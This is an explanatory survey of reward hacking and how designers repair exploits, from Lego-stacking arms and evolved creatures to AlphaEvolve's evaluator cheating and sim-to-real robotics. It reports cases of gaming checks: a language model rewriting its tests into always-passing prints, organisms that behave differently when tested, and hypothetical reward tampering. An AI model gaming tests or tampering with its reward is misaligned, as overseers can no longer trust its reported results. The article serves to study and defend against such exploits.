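# Repairing reward exploits in simulators and in the real world

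## What it means to repair an exploit, and where the repair can be made

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program, which researchers call the agent, acts on something, observes what happens and receives a number, the reward. Everything it acts on and observes is its environment, whether that is a simulated robot, a company's servers or a city's traffic. The agent's learned rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy so that the rewards add up to more. In the usual notation, training tries to increase

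$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\, r(x_t, u_t)\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the environment at step $t$, and $u_t$ is the agent's action at that step. The reward function $r$ turns what happened into a number. The discount $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the different ways a run can go.

The formula does not include the designer's intent. The designer wants some result and writes a reward function to represent it, but training pushes $J$ upward whether or not that result follows. When a policy earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend and would not accept, researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. An exploit is one particular way of doing it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) names reward hacking and harmful side effects as two broad ways an objective can be wrong,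 and illustrates reward hacking with a cleaning robot that games its reward function.

Designers who find an exploit usually try to fix it, and can do so in several places. A toy brick example illustrates most of them.

### The flipped brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 simulated seconds. The reward they cared about was 1 while the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise. Random movement almost never stacks two bricks, so with that reward alone the arm learned nothing. They therefore added rewards for partial progress, including 0.25 for having the first brick at least 3 cm above the table. They explained that this height is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

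In one failure found during reward design, a robot arm flipped a brick over and collected the grasping reward without a proper grasp, because the brick's height was measured at the wrong point. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, identifies that point as the brick's bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down. The post can be read as saying that the arm received more reward the higher the face went. In the original list of failures, the reward is a fixed amount past a height threshold, so the arm had no reason to lift the brick any further.

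Suppose the arm flips the brick at step 20 and keeps receiving the reward of 0.25 per step until the attempt ends. Ignoring the discount, the total reward is 130 × 0.25 = 32.5. A stack finished at step 60 and left standing gives 90 from then on. The reward function therefore gave more for stacking than for flipping, but the arm flipped the brick anyway, presumably because an untrained arm finds flipping by chance much sooner. Popov and colleagues report a second, similar failure in which the arm did not stack the bricks because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began.

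### Where the repair can go

The designers could use environment repair, which leaves the reward alone and changes the environment so that the exploit no longer works. In a simulator, for instance, they might lock the brick upright until the fingers close around it. Popov and colleagues tried a related change, starting attempts at random points along the path of an already trained controller. The plain reward for stacked bricks was then enough, and every training run learned the task within a million steps. They no longer needed the reward for grasping, which the flip had exploited. This method requires a controller or a human demonstrator that can already do the task.

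Objective repair changes what training pushes the agent to pursue or avoid, and leaves the environment as it is. The most obvious way to do this is to write a better reward function. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller description of a stacked brick would also require its top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. They add that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

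The designers can also repair the grader, meaning the program, model or person that decides whether the agent did the task. For the simulated arm, the grader is code that reads the bricks' positions directly from the simulator. On a physical arm, as Popov and colleagues point out, finding those positions takes extra instruments, and errors in their measurements carry over to the grader.

A constraint is another kind of objective repair. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form:

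$$\max_{\pi}\; R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^k(\pi) \le V_k, \quad k = 1, \dots, K$$

$R(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns, $C^k(\pi)$ is its total cost under the $k$-th constraint, and $V_k$ is the highest total cost the designers will tolerate under that constraint. For the brick, they could assign a cost of 1 to every step in which the brick lies upside down and set the limit at zero. The grasping reward would still be faulty, but no policy that relied on the flip would be allowed. One practical difficulty, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note, is that operators of real systems often take their safety constraints for granted and never write them down.

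Finally, designers can use containment, which limits the systems an agent can reach so that loopholes outside the limit do not matter. The brick-stacking policy outputs only nine joint velocities, so it cannot edit the file that holds its reward. Containment does not prevent the flip, though, because an arm that can stack bricks can also turn them over. It is more useful for agents that write software. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately gave a language model write access to the tests that scored its code. The model learned to replace the checks with print statements that always passed. The paper notes that outside such an experiment, removing write access is generally simpler than intervening inside the model.

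Developers mix these methods. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a large language model, describes cutting coding environments off from the network so that the agent could not download existing solutions. The developers also trained on alignment examples, which is a repair on the agent's side. They then set a separate "hack agent" to probe for remaining leaks, patched what it found, and repeated this until it found nothing. However, a weak hack agent may miss leaks that a stronger one would find. Krakovna and colleagues give a similar warning about training, where a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate solution to a slightly misspecified task that a weaker one would miss.

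### What makes a simulator easy to repair

A simulator is a program, and its designers have edit rights over all of it. Edit rights are the practical power to change the part of the environment in which an exploit lies. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (Park, Margolis and Agrawal, 2024) describes how robotics engineers routinely adjust the agent's actions and observations, its starting states, the resets and the conditions that end an attempt early. On one benchmark with a robot hand, a policy trained with all the hand-made choices scored 38,777, and one trained without the early-ending rule scored 0. Park and colleagues count the reward as part of the same "environment shaping", but for repair it is better to treat the reward separately, because a designer who cannot change the environment can often still rewrite the reward.

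The designers of a simulator can also replay a run, see exactly what happened, reset everything and try again with almost no effort. Since every copy of the simulator runs the same code, one fix applies to all of them.

Much of this carries over to software that the designers run themselves. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests language-model agents that use software tools, hardening the environment cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% while task success stayed at about 83%. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a shared pool of defences, so that a patch for one task's grader strengthens the graders for other tasks.

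Even a developer who can edit the environment may have to repair it more than once. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three leading models, told to look for exploits in 1,860 tasks from existing benchmarks, found them in 409 (22%). Many of these tasks had several exploits, so closing one could leave another open, and each patch required a new search.

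Outside the designers' own machines the advantages drop away, though not all at once or to the same extent.

With other people's software, replay is often still possible, since a designer can install a copy and test it. But the designer has no right to change the original, and even the owner's fix has to reach every installation separately. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of the telecom company Verizon's yearly security report, organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to use, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. These flaws had public warnings, so an obscure loophole found by a learning agent seems unlikely to be fixed faster or more often.

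Designers may own a robot outright and still be unable to reset it. A bad policy can put a physical system into a state it cannot recover from, and as *Leave no Trace* (2017) describes, learning then stops until a person resets it. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues add that there is often only one instance of a real system, with no separate copy for training, so every exploratory mistake affects the real system. Parts also wear in ways that nobody measures. Designers can still change the hardware. *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (Schneier, 2021) mentions a robot vacuum cleaner that was supposed to learn not to bump into things but learned to drive backwards, because it had no bump sensors at the back. A rear sensor would close that loophole, but it would have to be fitted to each machine.

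Legislators and regulators can change an institution's rules, but they are rarely the people who designed the agent. Schneier, a security technologist, treats tax loopholes as vulnerabilities in a system of rules. He points out that updating a tax code can take years and that some loopholes become too politically entrenched to close. He is more hopeful about new rules, because lawmakers could use AI to check them for loopholes before passing them.

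Designers have the fewest options for repair when a system interacts with people. They can warn or teach users, but they cannot reset a person's beliefs to an earlier state and try again, and a recommender system cannot directly observe its users' state of mind.

"Unpatchable" is a matter of degree. A loophole in a tax code can be repaired in principle, and so can a flaw in a server on the other side of the world. What matters in practice is who can make the change, how long it takes, and how much the agent can do in the meantime.

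### The objection that reality has no simulator bugs

One could doubt that this matters outside simulators, because many of the best-known exploits are bugs in simulated physics that a deployed robot would not encounter. In one, a walking robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

Krakovna and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer that the underlying problem was a false assumption, not the bug. The designers of the walking robot had assumed that the simulated ground behaved like real ground, so that moving forward would require walking. Training found a case in which the assumption was false. Any other false assumption would also allow an exploit, and designers leave most of their assumptions unstated because the relevant details never occur to them. More complicated tasks have more such details.

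Their example is a hypothetical system that learns to optimise a city's traffic. Its designers might assume, without saying so, that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, and a capable enough agent could find one and use it. This failure has the same form as the sliding robot's, though no simulator is involved.

Krakovna and colleagues then question an assumption that nearly everyone makes, that the agent's actions cannot affect the specification of the task. This holds for an agent in a sealed simulator. In the real world, the reward function is stored on a computer and the preferences it is supposed to serve are in people's heads, and an agent may be able to change either. The traffic system could satisfy its users and earn high reward by giving good directions, or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Krakovna and colleagues call the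 second kind of behaviour reward tampering. It makes repair harder because the agent can also alter the objective.

The traffic system is invented, so the argument shows that such exploits are possible in the real world, not that they are common. A year later, Schneier gave a reason to expect few of them at first. An AI can only optimise against rules that someone has put into a form a computer can use, and most of real life is too ambiguous for that. He made an exception for systems that are well specified and almost entirely digital, and agents now work in real software, which fits that description.

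The Lego brick also supports Krakovna and colleagues' view. The flip did not depend on a bug. A real brick has a bottom face too, so a real arm given the same faulty reward would also be rewarded for flipping it.

Designers who cannot edit the place where an exploit lies can still try containment, but a traffic system has to reach drivers to be useful, so its designers are left with repairing the objective. To do that, somebody or something must be able to recognise the exploit. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied a small language model that had learned to tamper with its tests. A flat penalty for detected hacking reduced the behaviour, and the effect carried over to coding problems outside the training task, where the hacking rate fell from 0.38 to 0.15 on one set and from 0.14 to 0.03 on another. The penalty worked because the experimenters had a signal that told them when a hack occurred.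 A designer who never thought of the loophole has no such signal. The brick exploit, for example, could be repaired only after somebody noticed that the arm was flipping the brick.

Two questions therefore need answers from actual cases. When designers cannot change the environment, do they have to repair the objective instead, and has that worked where they have done it? The cases range from evolved virtual creatures and a boat that raced in circles to the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

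## Simulated creatures: correcting the physics code

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that could walk, swim and jump. Some of the early ones got their speed or height from faults in his set-up, which he corrected as he found them. His creatures are a good first test of whether repair works when the designer can change any part of the set-up.

Sims used an evolutionary algorithm, not reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores each one, copies the best scorers with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. The score, called fitness, serves as the reward. Selection depends only on the score, so an exploit spreads through the population just as a good solution would.

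Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020; preprint 2018) collected Sims's story and others like it in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, with their contributors as co-authors.

### Creatures that fell over

Sims built his creatures from connected blocks, with small neural networks that set the torque at each joint. Bodies and networks evolved together. For walking, fitness was the creature's average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further.

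A tall body starts with stored energy. If its centre of mass is 2 m up, a fall that turned all of that energy into motion would give it a speed of about 6 m/s. Sims repaired the exploit by letting each creature settle at the start of the simulation before its movement counted, so a tower would already have collapsed when scoring began. Lehman and colleagues mention no further exploit among the walkers.

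Peter Krcah, who bred jumping creatures on a different simulator, had less success. His first fitness measure was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally produced a tall tower that scored well without moving. He then scored each creature by the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better. When he watched them, he saw a long pole with a heavy "head" on top. The pole kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, swinging the foot high into the air.

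Krcah could edit the simulator, but both exploits came from flaws in his first and second measures of jumping, not from physics bugs.

### Energy from a numerical error

Sims's swimmers exploited a fault in the simulated physics. A simulator computes motion in small time steps. The simplest method, explicit Euler, treats the velocity and acceleration at the start of each step as constant until the step ends. This worked well for typical motion, but in fast motion the errors could accumulate, and some creatures reached unrealistic speeds through the water by quickly twitching small body parts.

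A mass on a spring shows where the extra energy comes from. Let $x$ be its position, $v$ its velocity, $\omega$ the frequency of its swing (in radians per second) and $h$ the length of a step. Explicit Euler computes

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\,\omega^2 x_n$$

The energy per unit of mass is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$, and on a real frictionless spring it stays constant. Putting the two updates into this formula, the cross terms cancel and leave

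$$E_{n+1} = (1 + \omega^2 h^2)\,E_n$$

Every step therefore adds energy, wherever the mass is in its swing. With $\omega = 10$ per second and $h = 0.01$ s, each step multiplies the energy by 1.01. After one second, or 100 steps, the energy has grown by a factor of $1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$. With $h = 0.001$ s, the factor per step is only 1.0001, but a second takes 1,000 steps, so the energy still grows by about 10 percent. Over a ten-second trial with this smaller step, the energy grows by a factor of 2.7.

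Faster movement makes the error much worse. Doubling $\omega$ to 20 at the original step size multiplies the energy by about 50 in one second. Drag from the water helps explain why the fault could stay hidden. Suppose drag adds $-c\,v$ to the acceleration. Over many steps the energy then changes by a factor of $1 - ch + \omega^2 h^2$ per step, so it grows only if $\omega^2 h$ is larger than $c$. With $h = 0.01$ s and $c = 2$ per second, a movement at $\omega = 10$ dies away while one at $\omega = 20$ gains energy, so tests of only slow movements would not have revealed the fault.

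Changing the method repairs this better than taking smaller steps, because steps ten times smaller require ten times as many of them and still leave some of the error. If the simulator updates the velocity first and then uses the *new* velocity to update the position, the quantity $v^2 + \omega^2 x^2 - h\omega^2 x v$ stays exactly constant. For $\omega h = 0.1$, this keeps the energy of the frictionless spring within about 5 percent of a fixed value, however long the simulation runs. The energy still grows if $\omega h$ goes above 2, so very fast movements still need a limit.

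A creature is more complicated than a spring, and Lehman and colleagues do not give Sims's step size or his exact patch. They do describe a second bug, in the collision code, that threw a creature into the air when it brought the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way. After Sims patched these exploits, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

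Nick Cheney and colleagues ran into a related problem when evolving soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator adjusted its step size automatically, and it took larger, less accurate steps for bodies with fewer cells. Selection then favoured bodies with only a few cells. During a long step, the bottom cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and the physics engine pushed them out again. The push gave the robots free energy, which they used to vibrate across the floor. The repair increased damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size, and corrected the rule for the step size. The collection mentions no exploit after this repair.

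Researchers still encounter such bugs. *EC surprising us again* (2026), a post from a laboratory at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, describes a student who evolved a soft robot with a standard algorithm. The fitness curve rose and then levelled off, as it would in a healthy run. The supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video, which showed the robot flying away because of a bug in the physics simulation. The supervisor advises looking at the results as well as the scores. The post does not mention a repair.

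### A brake and a carbon model

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to bring the aircraft to a smooth halt. Feldt expected the evolution to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He couldn't find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator.

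The simulator miscalculated the force when the hook caught the cable. Computers store many numbers in a fixed amount of memory, and a number that is too large can roll over to zero. A 16-bit counter, for example, goes up to 65,535, and adding one more gives 0. The evolved software created a force so large that the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which meant no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, and so a perfect score. Storing the force in a larger format, or checking its range, would presumably have closed the loophole, but Lehman and colleagues do not say what Feldt did about it. They say the experience led him to propose using evolution to find software bugs.

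In another project, William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cages known as buckyballs. The search calculated fitness using the physicists' well-vetted model of the forces between atoms. It put every atom at the same point in space, which the model scored as very low in energy. The team patched the model to forbid this, but the next run again produced very low energies by breaking a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

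### Organisms that behaved differently when tested

Rewriting the test was not enough for Charles Ofria, who studies evolution with self-copying computer programs. These digital organisms compete for processor time and have no fitness function. The ones that copy themselves faster leave more copies. Lehman and colleagues do not name the platform in this story, but it was presumably Avida, which *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) credits to Ofria and Wilke.

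Ofria wanted to know how organisms become robust to harmful mutations. An organism could also do well by performing certain tasks, which let it run its code faster and so copy itself faster. To separate the two effects, he tried to block every mutation that sped up copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates should then have stayed flat, and at first they did, but later they began to rise.

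Ofria found that the test always gave the organisms the same inputs. Some had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever those inputs appeared, so they looked harmless in the test but copied quickly everywhere else.

He repaired the test environment by drawing its inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still went up, because organisms now performed the speed-up tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test.

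Repeating the test would not have closed this gap. Ten independent tests would catch 99.9 percent of organisms that perform the task half of the time, but only 65 percent of those that perform it a tenth of the time. More testing would therefore have favoured organisms that rarely did the task, and with a large population and many generations, some would have kept getting through.

Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. An organism's behavior in the separate test no longer mattered. This repaired the grader more than the environment, and it was possible because Ofria could read every organism's copying rate while the experiment ran.

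### Hide-and-seek

The designers of OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents left a loophole open, and the opposing agents partly closed it. Baker and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two teams in a physics simulator. Hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to get in, and the hiders then learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. The researchers thought this would be the last new strategy.

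After 380 million games the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and ride it to the shelter. They could do this because the simulator let an agent push itself along without touching the ground, and if the agent held on to the box underneath it, the box moved too. The designers could have required contact with the ground, but they left the rule as it was, and the hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building anything. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box, and the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned this defence.

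It is not entirely clear whether box surfing counts as reward hacking. Baker and colleagues present it as the fifth of the six stages of strategy that make up their main result. But they also list it among the ways agents exploited small inaccuracies, and suggest future research on environments without such behaviour. The same list includes hiders who ran away from the environment behind a shield of boxes. The reward included a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the play area, but Baker and colleagues do not say whether they added it because of the runaways.

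### Verifiers in mathematics

In mathematics, a designer can sometimes prove that an exploit is closed. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model writes variations on programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores them. The best programs become the starting point for the next round. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited weaknesses in the evaluator instead of solving the problem.

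AlphaEvolve exploited the scoring program on the first problem tried, which asked for a function that makes a certain ratio of integrals as large as possible. The program computed the integrals numerically, and such methods typically evaluate a function at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve could submit any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that suited the integration method and got an impossibly high score. Earlier mathematicians had proved that the best possible value lies between 0.37 and 0.411, so any score above 0.411 had to be wrong, but a false score of 0.40 would have looked like an improvement on the lower bound.

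Georgiev and colleagues write that if they tried again, they would accept only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed size. The integrals of a step function reduce to finite sums, so there would be no approximation to exploit. The same restriction had led to improvements on the best known results for related problems.

In a problem about networks, they did make the repair, and it worked. The task was to find the smallest possible density of triangles for every density of connections. AlphaEvolve submitted 100 networks, each of which gave one point on a graph. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and used the area underneath as the score, with lower scores being better. The score soon fell below that of the known optimal curve, which should have been impossible. The true curve bulges upward in places, and AlphaEvolve had spaced its points so that the straight lines cut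 off as much of the bulges as possible.

For the repair they used a proven fact about the true curve $C$. For any two densities $\rho \le \rho'$,

$$C(\rho) \le C(\rho') \le C(\rho) + 3(\rho' - \rho)$$

The curve never falls and never rises with a slope steeper than 3. The new evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left of each submitted point and a line of slope 3 to its right, then measured the area below all of these lines. That area always contains the whole region under the true curve, so no choice of points can score better than the true curve. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct answer.

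Rounding errors also need repair. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so 1 + 10⁻¹⁷ − 1 comes out as 0, and a program that checks whether a quantity is positive can miss a tiny violation. Exact arithmetic with fractions avoids this problem but is slower. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues used both a fast verifier, which they call "leaky", and a slower, more reliable one that used fractions. For a related problem about packing spheres, they had to use extended precision and fractions. A third problem was to find how many infinitely long cylinders can all touch one another. The search could have exploited numerical inaccuracies by using nearly parallel cylinders, so they required all the contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of 100 units.

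### How far the record can be trusted

In three of the cases above from Lehman and colleagues (Krcah's jumpers, the carbon model and Ofria's organisms), another exploit followed the first repair. They mention none after the repairs to Sims's creatures and the soft robots. These cases don't show how often such repairs fail, because the organisers asked for surprising stories and published what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and a repair that failed makes a better story than one that worked. They also say that researchers usually treat these surprises as obstacles, fix the bug and move on, so many uneventful repairs may never have been written down.

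The selection of stories could also make repair look more successful than it was. Contributors wrote about exploits that somebody had noticed, often many years earlier, and some stories end with the patch. If a story mentions no further exploit, there may have been none, nobody may have looked, or the experiment may have ended. The collection describes itself as fact-checked, but it relies mostly on the researchers' own accounts.

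The paper by Georgiev and colleagues is better evidence in one way, since they set out to report every problem they tried, including the failures. But it also does not report how often AlphaEvolve exploited an evaluator.

In these cases, designers who owned the environment could usually change it, often with a small amount of code. The repairs that did not last had blocked one particular trick, such as putting all the atoms at one point. Ofria's final rule and the slope bound did last, and both ruled out every way of getting the false result, including ways nobody had found yet. To write such a rule, a designer must be able to define a false result exactly. Ofria could define it as any organism that out-copied its ancestors, and the mathematicians had a theorem. Neither of the two measures the collection describes for Krcah's creatures captured jumping.

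As with the flipped brick, somebody also has to notice the exploit. People noticed most of these exploits because the score was too good or the behaviour looked absurd on video. An exploit that raised the score by a believable amount, in a problem that nobody can watch, would probably not appear in these records.

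## Robots and circuits on real hardware: varying what cannot be corrected

Correcting the physics code was enough for Sims because his creatures existed only in simulation. Robot designers can also correct their simulators, but their policies must work on physical machines, whose physics they cannot change. If a policy relies on a simulator error, the trick stops working on the robot.

In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review of the field, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) note that simulators often underestimate friction. A policy trained with too little friction may send motor commands that are too weak to move the real robot. Errors in other quantities can make the robot unstable, endangering the machine and anyone near it. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) also warned, in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, that policies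 which exploit a flawed physics model can damage the robot.

Roboticists call the mismatch between a simulator and the real robot the reality gap. Designers can narrow it by measuring the robot and correcting the simulator, but the 2021 review describes a consensus that more accuracy will not close it. Every simulator leaves out some physics, relies on estimated masses and friction, and computes motion in finite steps.

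### Why the simulated score is too high

A simulator can overstate a policy's performance even if it has no bugs. Suppose a designer doesn't know a robot's exact masses and friction, and describes each possible world by a list of such values, $\xi$. Let $J(\theta, \xi)$ be the expected total reward in world $\xi$ of a policy with parameters $\theta$. The designer wants a high average over all plausible worlds, but can simulate only $n$ of them:

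$$\hat{J}_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta, \xi_i)$$

Muratore and colleagues define the simulation optimization bias as

$$b = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\max_{\theta} \hat{J}_n(\theta)\right] - \max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right] \;\ge\; 0$$

The first term is the best average score that any policy achieves on the $n$ sampled worlds, averaged over the samples the designer might have drawn. The second is the best average score that any policy could achieve over all the worlds. The first is always at least as large as the second. For a policy fixed in advance, the average score on the sampled worlds is an unbiased estimate of its average over all the worlds. But training chooses the policy after the worlds are drawn, so it favours policies that happen to suit that sample.

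For example, a robot might push a puck across a floor that is equally likely to be slippery or rough. The slippery floor needs a push of strength 1 and the rough floor a push of strength 2, and the penalty is the square of the error. The best single push is 1.5, with a penalty of 0.25 on either floor. A designer who simulates only one floor will find a push with a penalty of 0 on that floor. In reality, that push is right half the time and off by 1 otherwise, so the average penalty is 0.5. With $n$ simulated floors, the average penalty is $0.25(1 - 1/n)$ in simulation and $0.25(1 + 1/n)$ in reality. For ten floors, that gives 0.225 and 0.275.

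Muratore and colleagues give the example of a person who wakes up in a catapult on either Mars or Venus and must set the spring to fly as low as possible. Optimizing the setting over 30 randomly drawn worlds gave a bias of about 0.91 m, meaning that the simulated flight was that much lower than the best setting could achieve on average.

Sampling more worlds reduces the bias, but the formula assumes reality is one more draw from the same set of worlds. An error that all the simulated worlds share does not shrink as $n$ grows. For instance, changing the weight of the boxes in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game would presumably not remove the rule that let agents ride on them. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the real system lies within the range of simulated ones, and that nobody can guarantee this.

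### Training on many simulators at once

In 1995 Nick Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors during training. The 2021 review calls the result arguably the first transfer of a controller from simulation to a real robot. In 1997 Jakobi proposed that a simulator can be inaccurate and incomplete, as long as the controllers evolved in it do well *reliably*.

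Noise can keep controllers from relying on a feature that the simulator gets wrong. For example, a simulated sensor may respond to a wall in a way that the real one does not. If the designer varies that response enough from trial to trial, a controller that relies on it will sometimes fail. The controllers that succeed every time must be using something else, and they have a better chance of working on the robot.

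Domain randomization extends this to the physics. The designer leaves the reward function alone and does not try to find the correct value of each uncertain quantity. Training instead maximizes the average over a whole distribution $p$ of simulators:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(x_t, u_t) \,\middle|\, \theta, \xi\right]\right]$$

The inner average is over possible runs in one simulator, and the outer average is over simulators. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used this objective to teach a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. The reward was 0 when the puck was within 7 cm of the target and −1 otherwise.

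At the start of each attempt, their program drew new values for the masses of the arm's links, the damping in its joints, the puck's mass and friction, the height of the table and several other quantities. These stayed fixed until the attempt ended, while the delay between actions and the noise on the sensors changed at every step. In all they randomized 95 parameters, many over wide ranges. A link could weigh between a quarter and four times its default, and a joint's damping could range from a fifth to twenty times its default. The training algorithm used many such attempts to improve the average reward. Training took about 100 million steps, or eight hours on 100 processor cores.

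Peng and colleagues did little to match the simulator to the robot and did no training on the physical arm. They compared several kinds of policy, with these success rates:

| Policy | Randomized simulators | Real arm | Trials on real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory, randomized training | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions as input, randomized training | 0.87 | 0.70 | 20 |
| No memory, randomized training | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
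| No memory, one simulator only | 0.51 | 0.00 | 10 |

A policy without memory has to find one behaviour that works tolerably everywhere, like the push of 1.5 in the example above. A policy with memory can do better by observing how the arm and the puck respond and adjusting. The trained arm still succeeded in 91 percent of attempts when the experimenters stuck a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck.

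The most useful result for judging this kind of repair comes from Peng and colleagues, who left out one source of variation at a time during training. Success on the real arm fell from 0.89 to 0.29 without variation in the delay between actions, and to 0.25 without sensor noise. Holding the puck's friction constant reduced it to 0.48, and holding the masses of the links constant reduced it to 0.64. With only 12 to 27 trials per condition, the exact order is uncertain, but the drops for delay and sensor noise are too large to be explained by chance. Policies trained with over 90 other quantities varying still failed most of the time if one important quantity was left out.

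Muratore and colleagues used the simulation optimization bias to decide when to stop training. They trained a candidate policy on a set of random worlds, then made several reference policies that started from the candidate but were trained in new worlds. If the reference policies did much better in those worlds, the candidate had probably adapted too closely to its own sample, and the program repeated the process with more worlds. It stopped when the estimated performance gap, plus a margin for statistical error, fell below a threshold.

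Muratore and colleagues tried the policies they had trained with randomization on two small machines. One tilts a plate to bring a ball to its centre, and the other moves a cart to balance a pole. For comparison, they also trained policies on a single simulator that used the manufacturer's values. Those policies solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial. The policies trained with randomization worked in most cases, though all policies had more trouble with the pole. Muratore and colleagues suspected that the cause was wear in a plastic gear, which the simulator did not model.

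### Picking a policy for a humanoid robot

Even with such methods, developers choose among trained policies by trying them on the robot. During training, the average reward rises and then fluctuates around a plateau, and a developer can save a policy at any point on that plateau. Developers usually test the high-scoring policies and keep one that works, which Khor and Weng (2025) call "cherry-picking" in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*.

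To test whether simulation could predict which policy to choose, Khor and Weng trained walking policies for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, and ranked 13 of them by how well they stepped in place on the real robot. They compared this ranking with simulated ones using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. The correlation with the training reward was negative. The correlations with a simulated copy of the real test and with a simulation in which a trained attacker pushed the robot both stayed below 0.25.

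Khor and Weng propose a pessimistic score instead. It is the average reward over the states the robot passed through in simulation, with more weight on the bad ones. A limit $k$ sets how far the weighted distribution may differ from the original. With the best value of $k$, the correlation reached 0.55. This is weak evidence, since with 13 policies chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in twenty, and Khor and Weng have no rule for choosing $k$ in advance.

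They also had five policies walk over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The simulator contained none of these objects and instead applied forces of up to 20 newtons to the robot's ankles and feet. The simulated and real rankings of the policies matched exactly on the full reward, but on a reward for stability alone their correlation was −0.3. Five policies are too few to conclude much from these correlations. In the more informative joint recordings, the simulated pushes made the joints move over a wider and less regular range than the real obstacles did.

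### A circuit that used its chip

In the robot cases, the exploit existed only in the simulator. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used no simulator in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). He evolved a circuit on a real chip that a computer could rewire, and scored each candidate by measuring what the chip did.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Thompson gave it a corner of 100 cells and no clock, although each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds and the tones repeat only every 1 or 0.1 milliseconds. A string of 1,800 bits set the wiring. The evolutionary algorithm kept 50 such strings and scored each by the difference between its circuit's average output voltages for the two tones.

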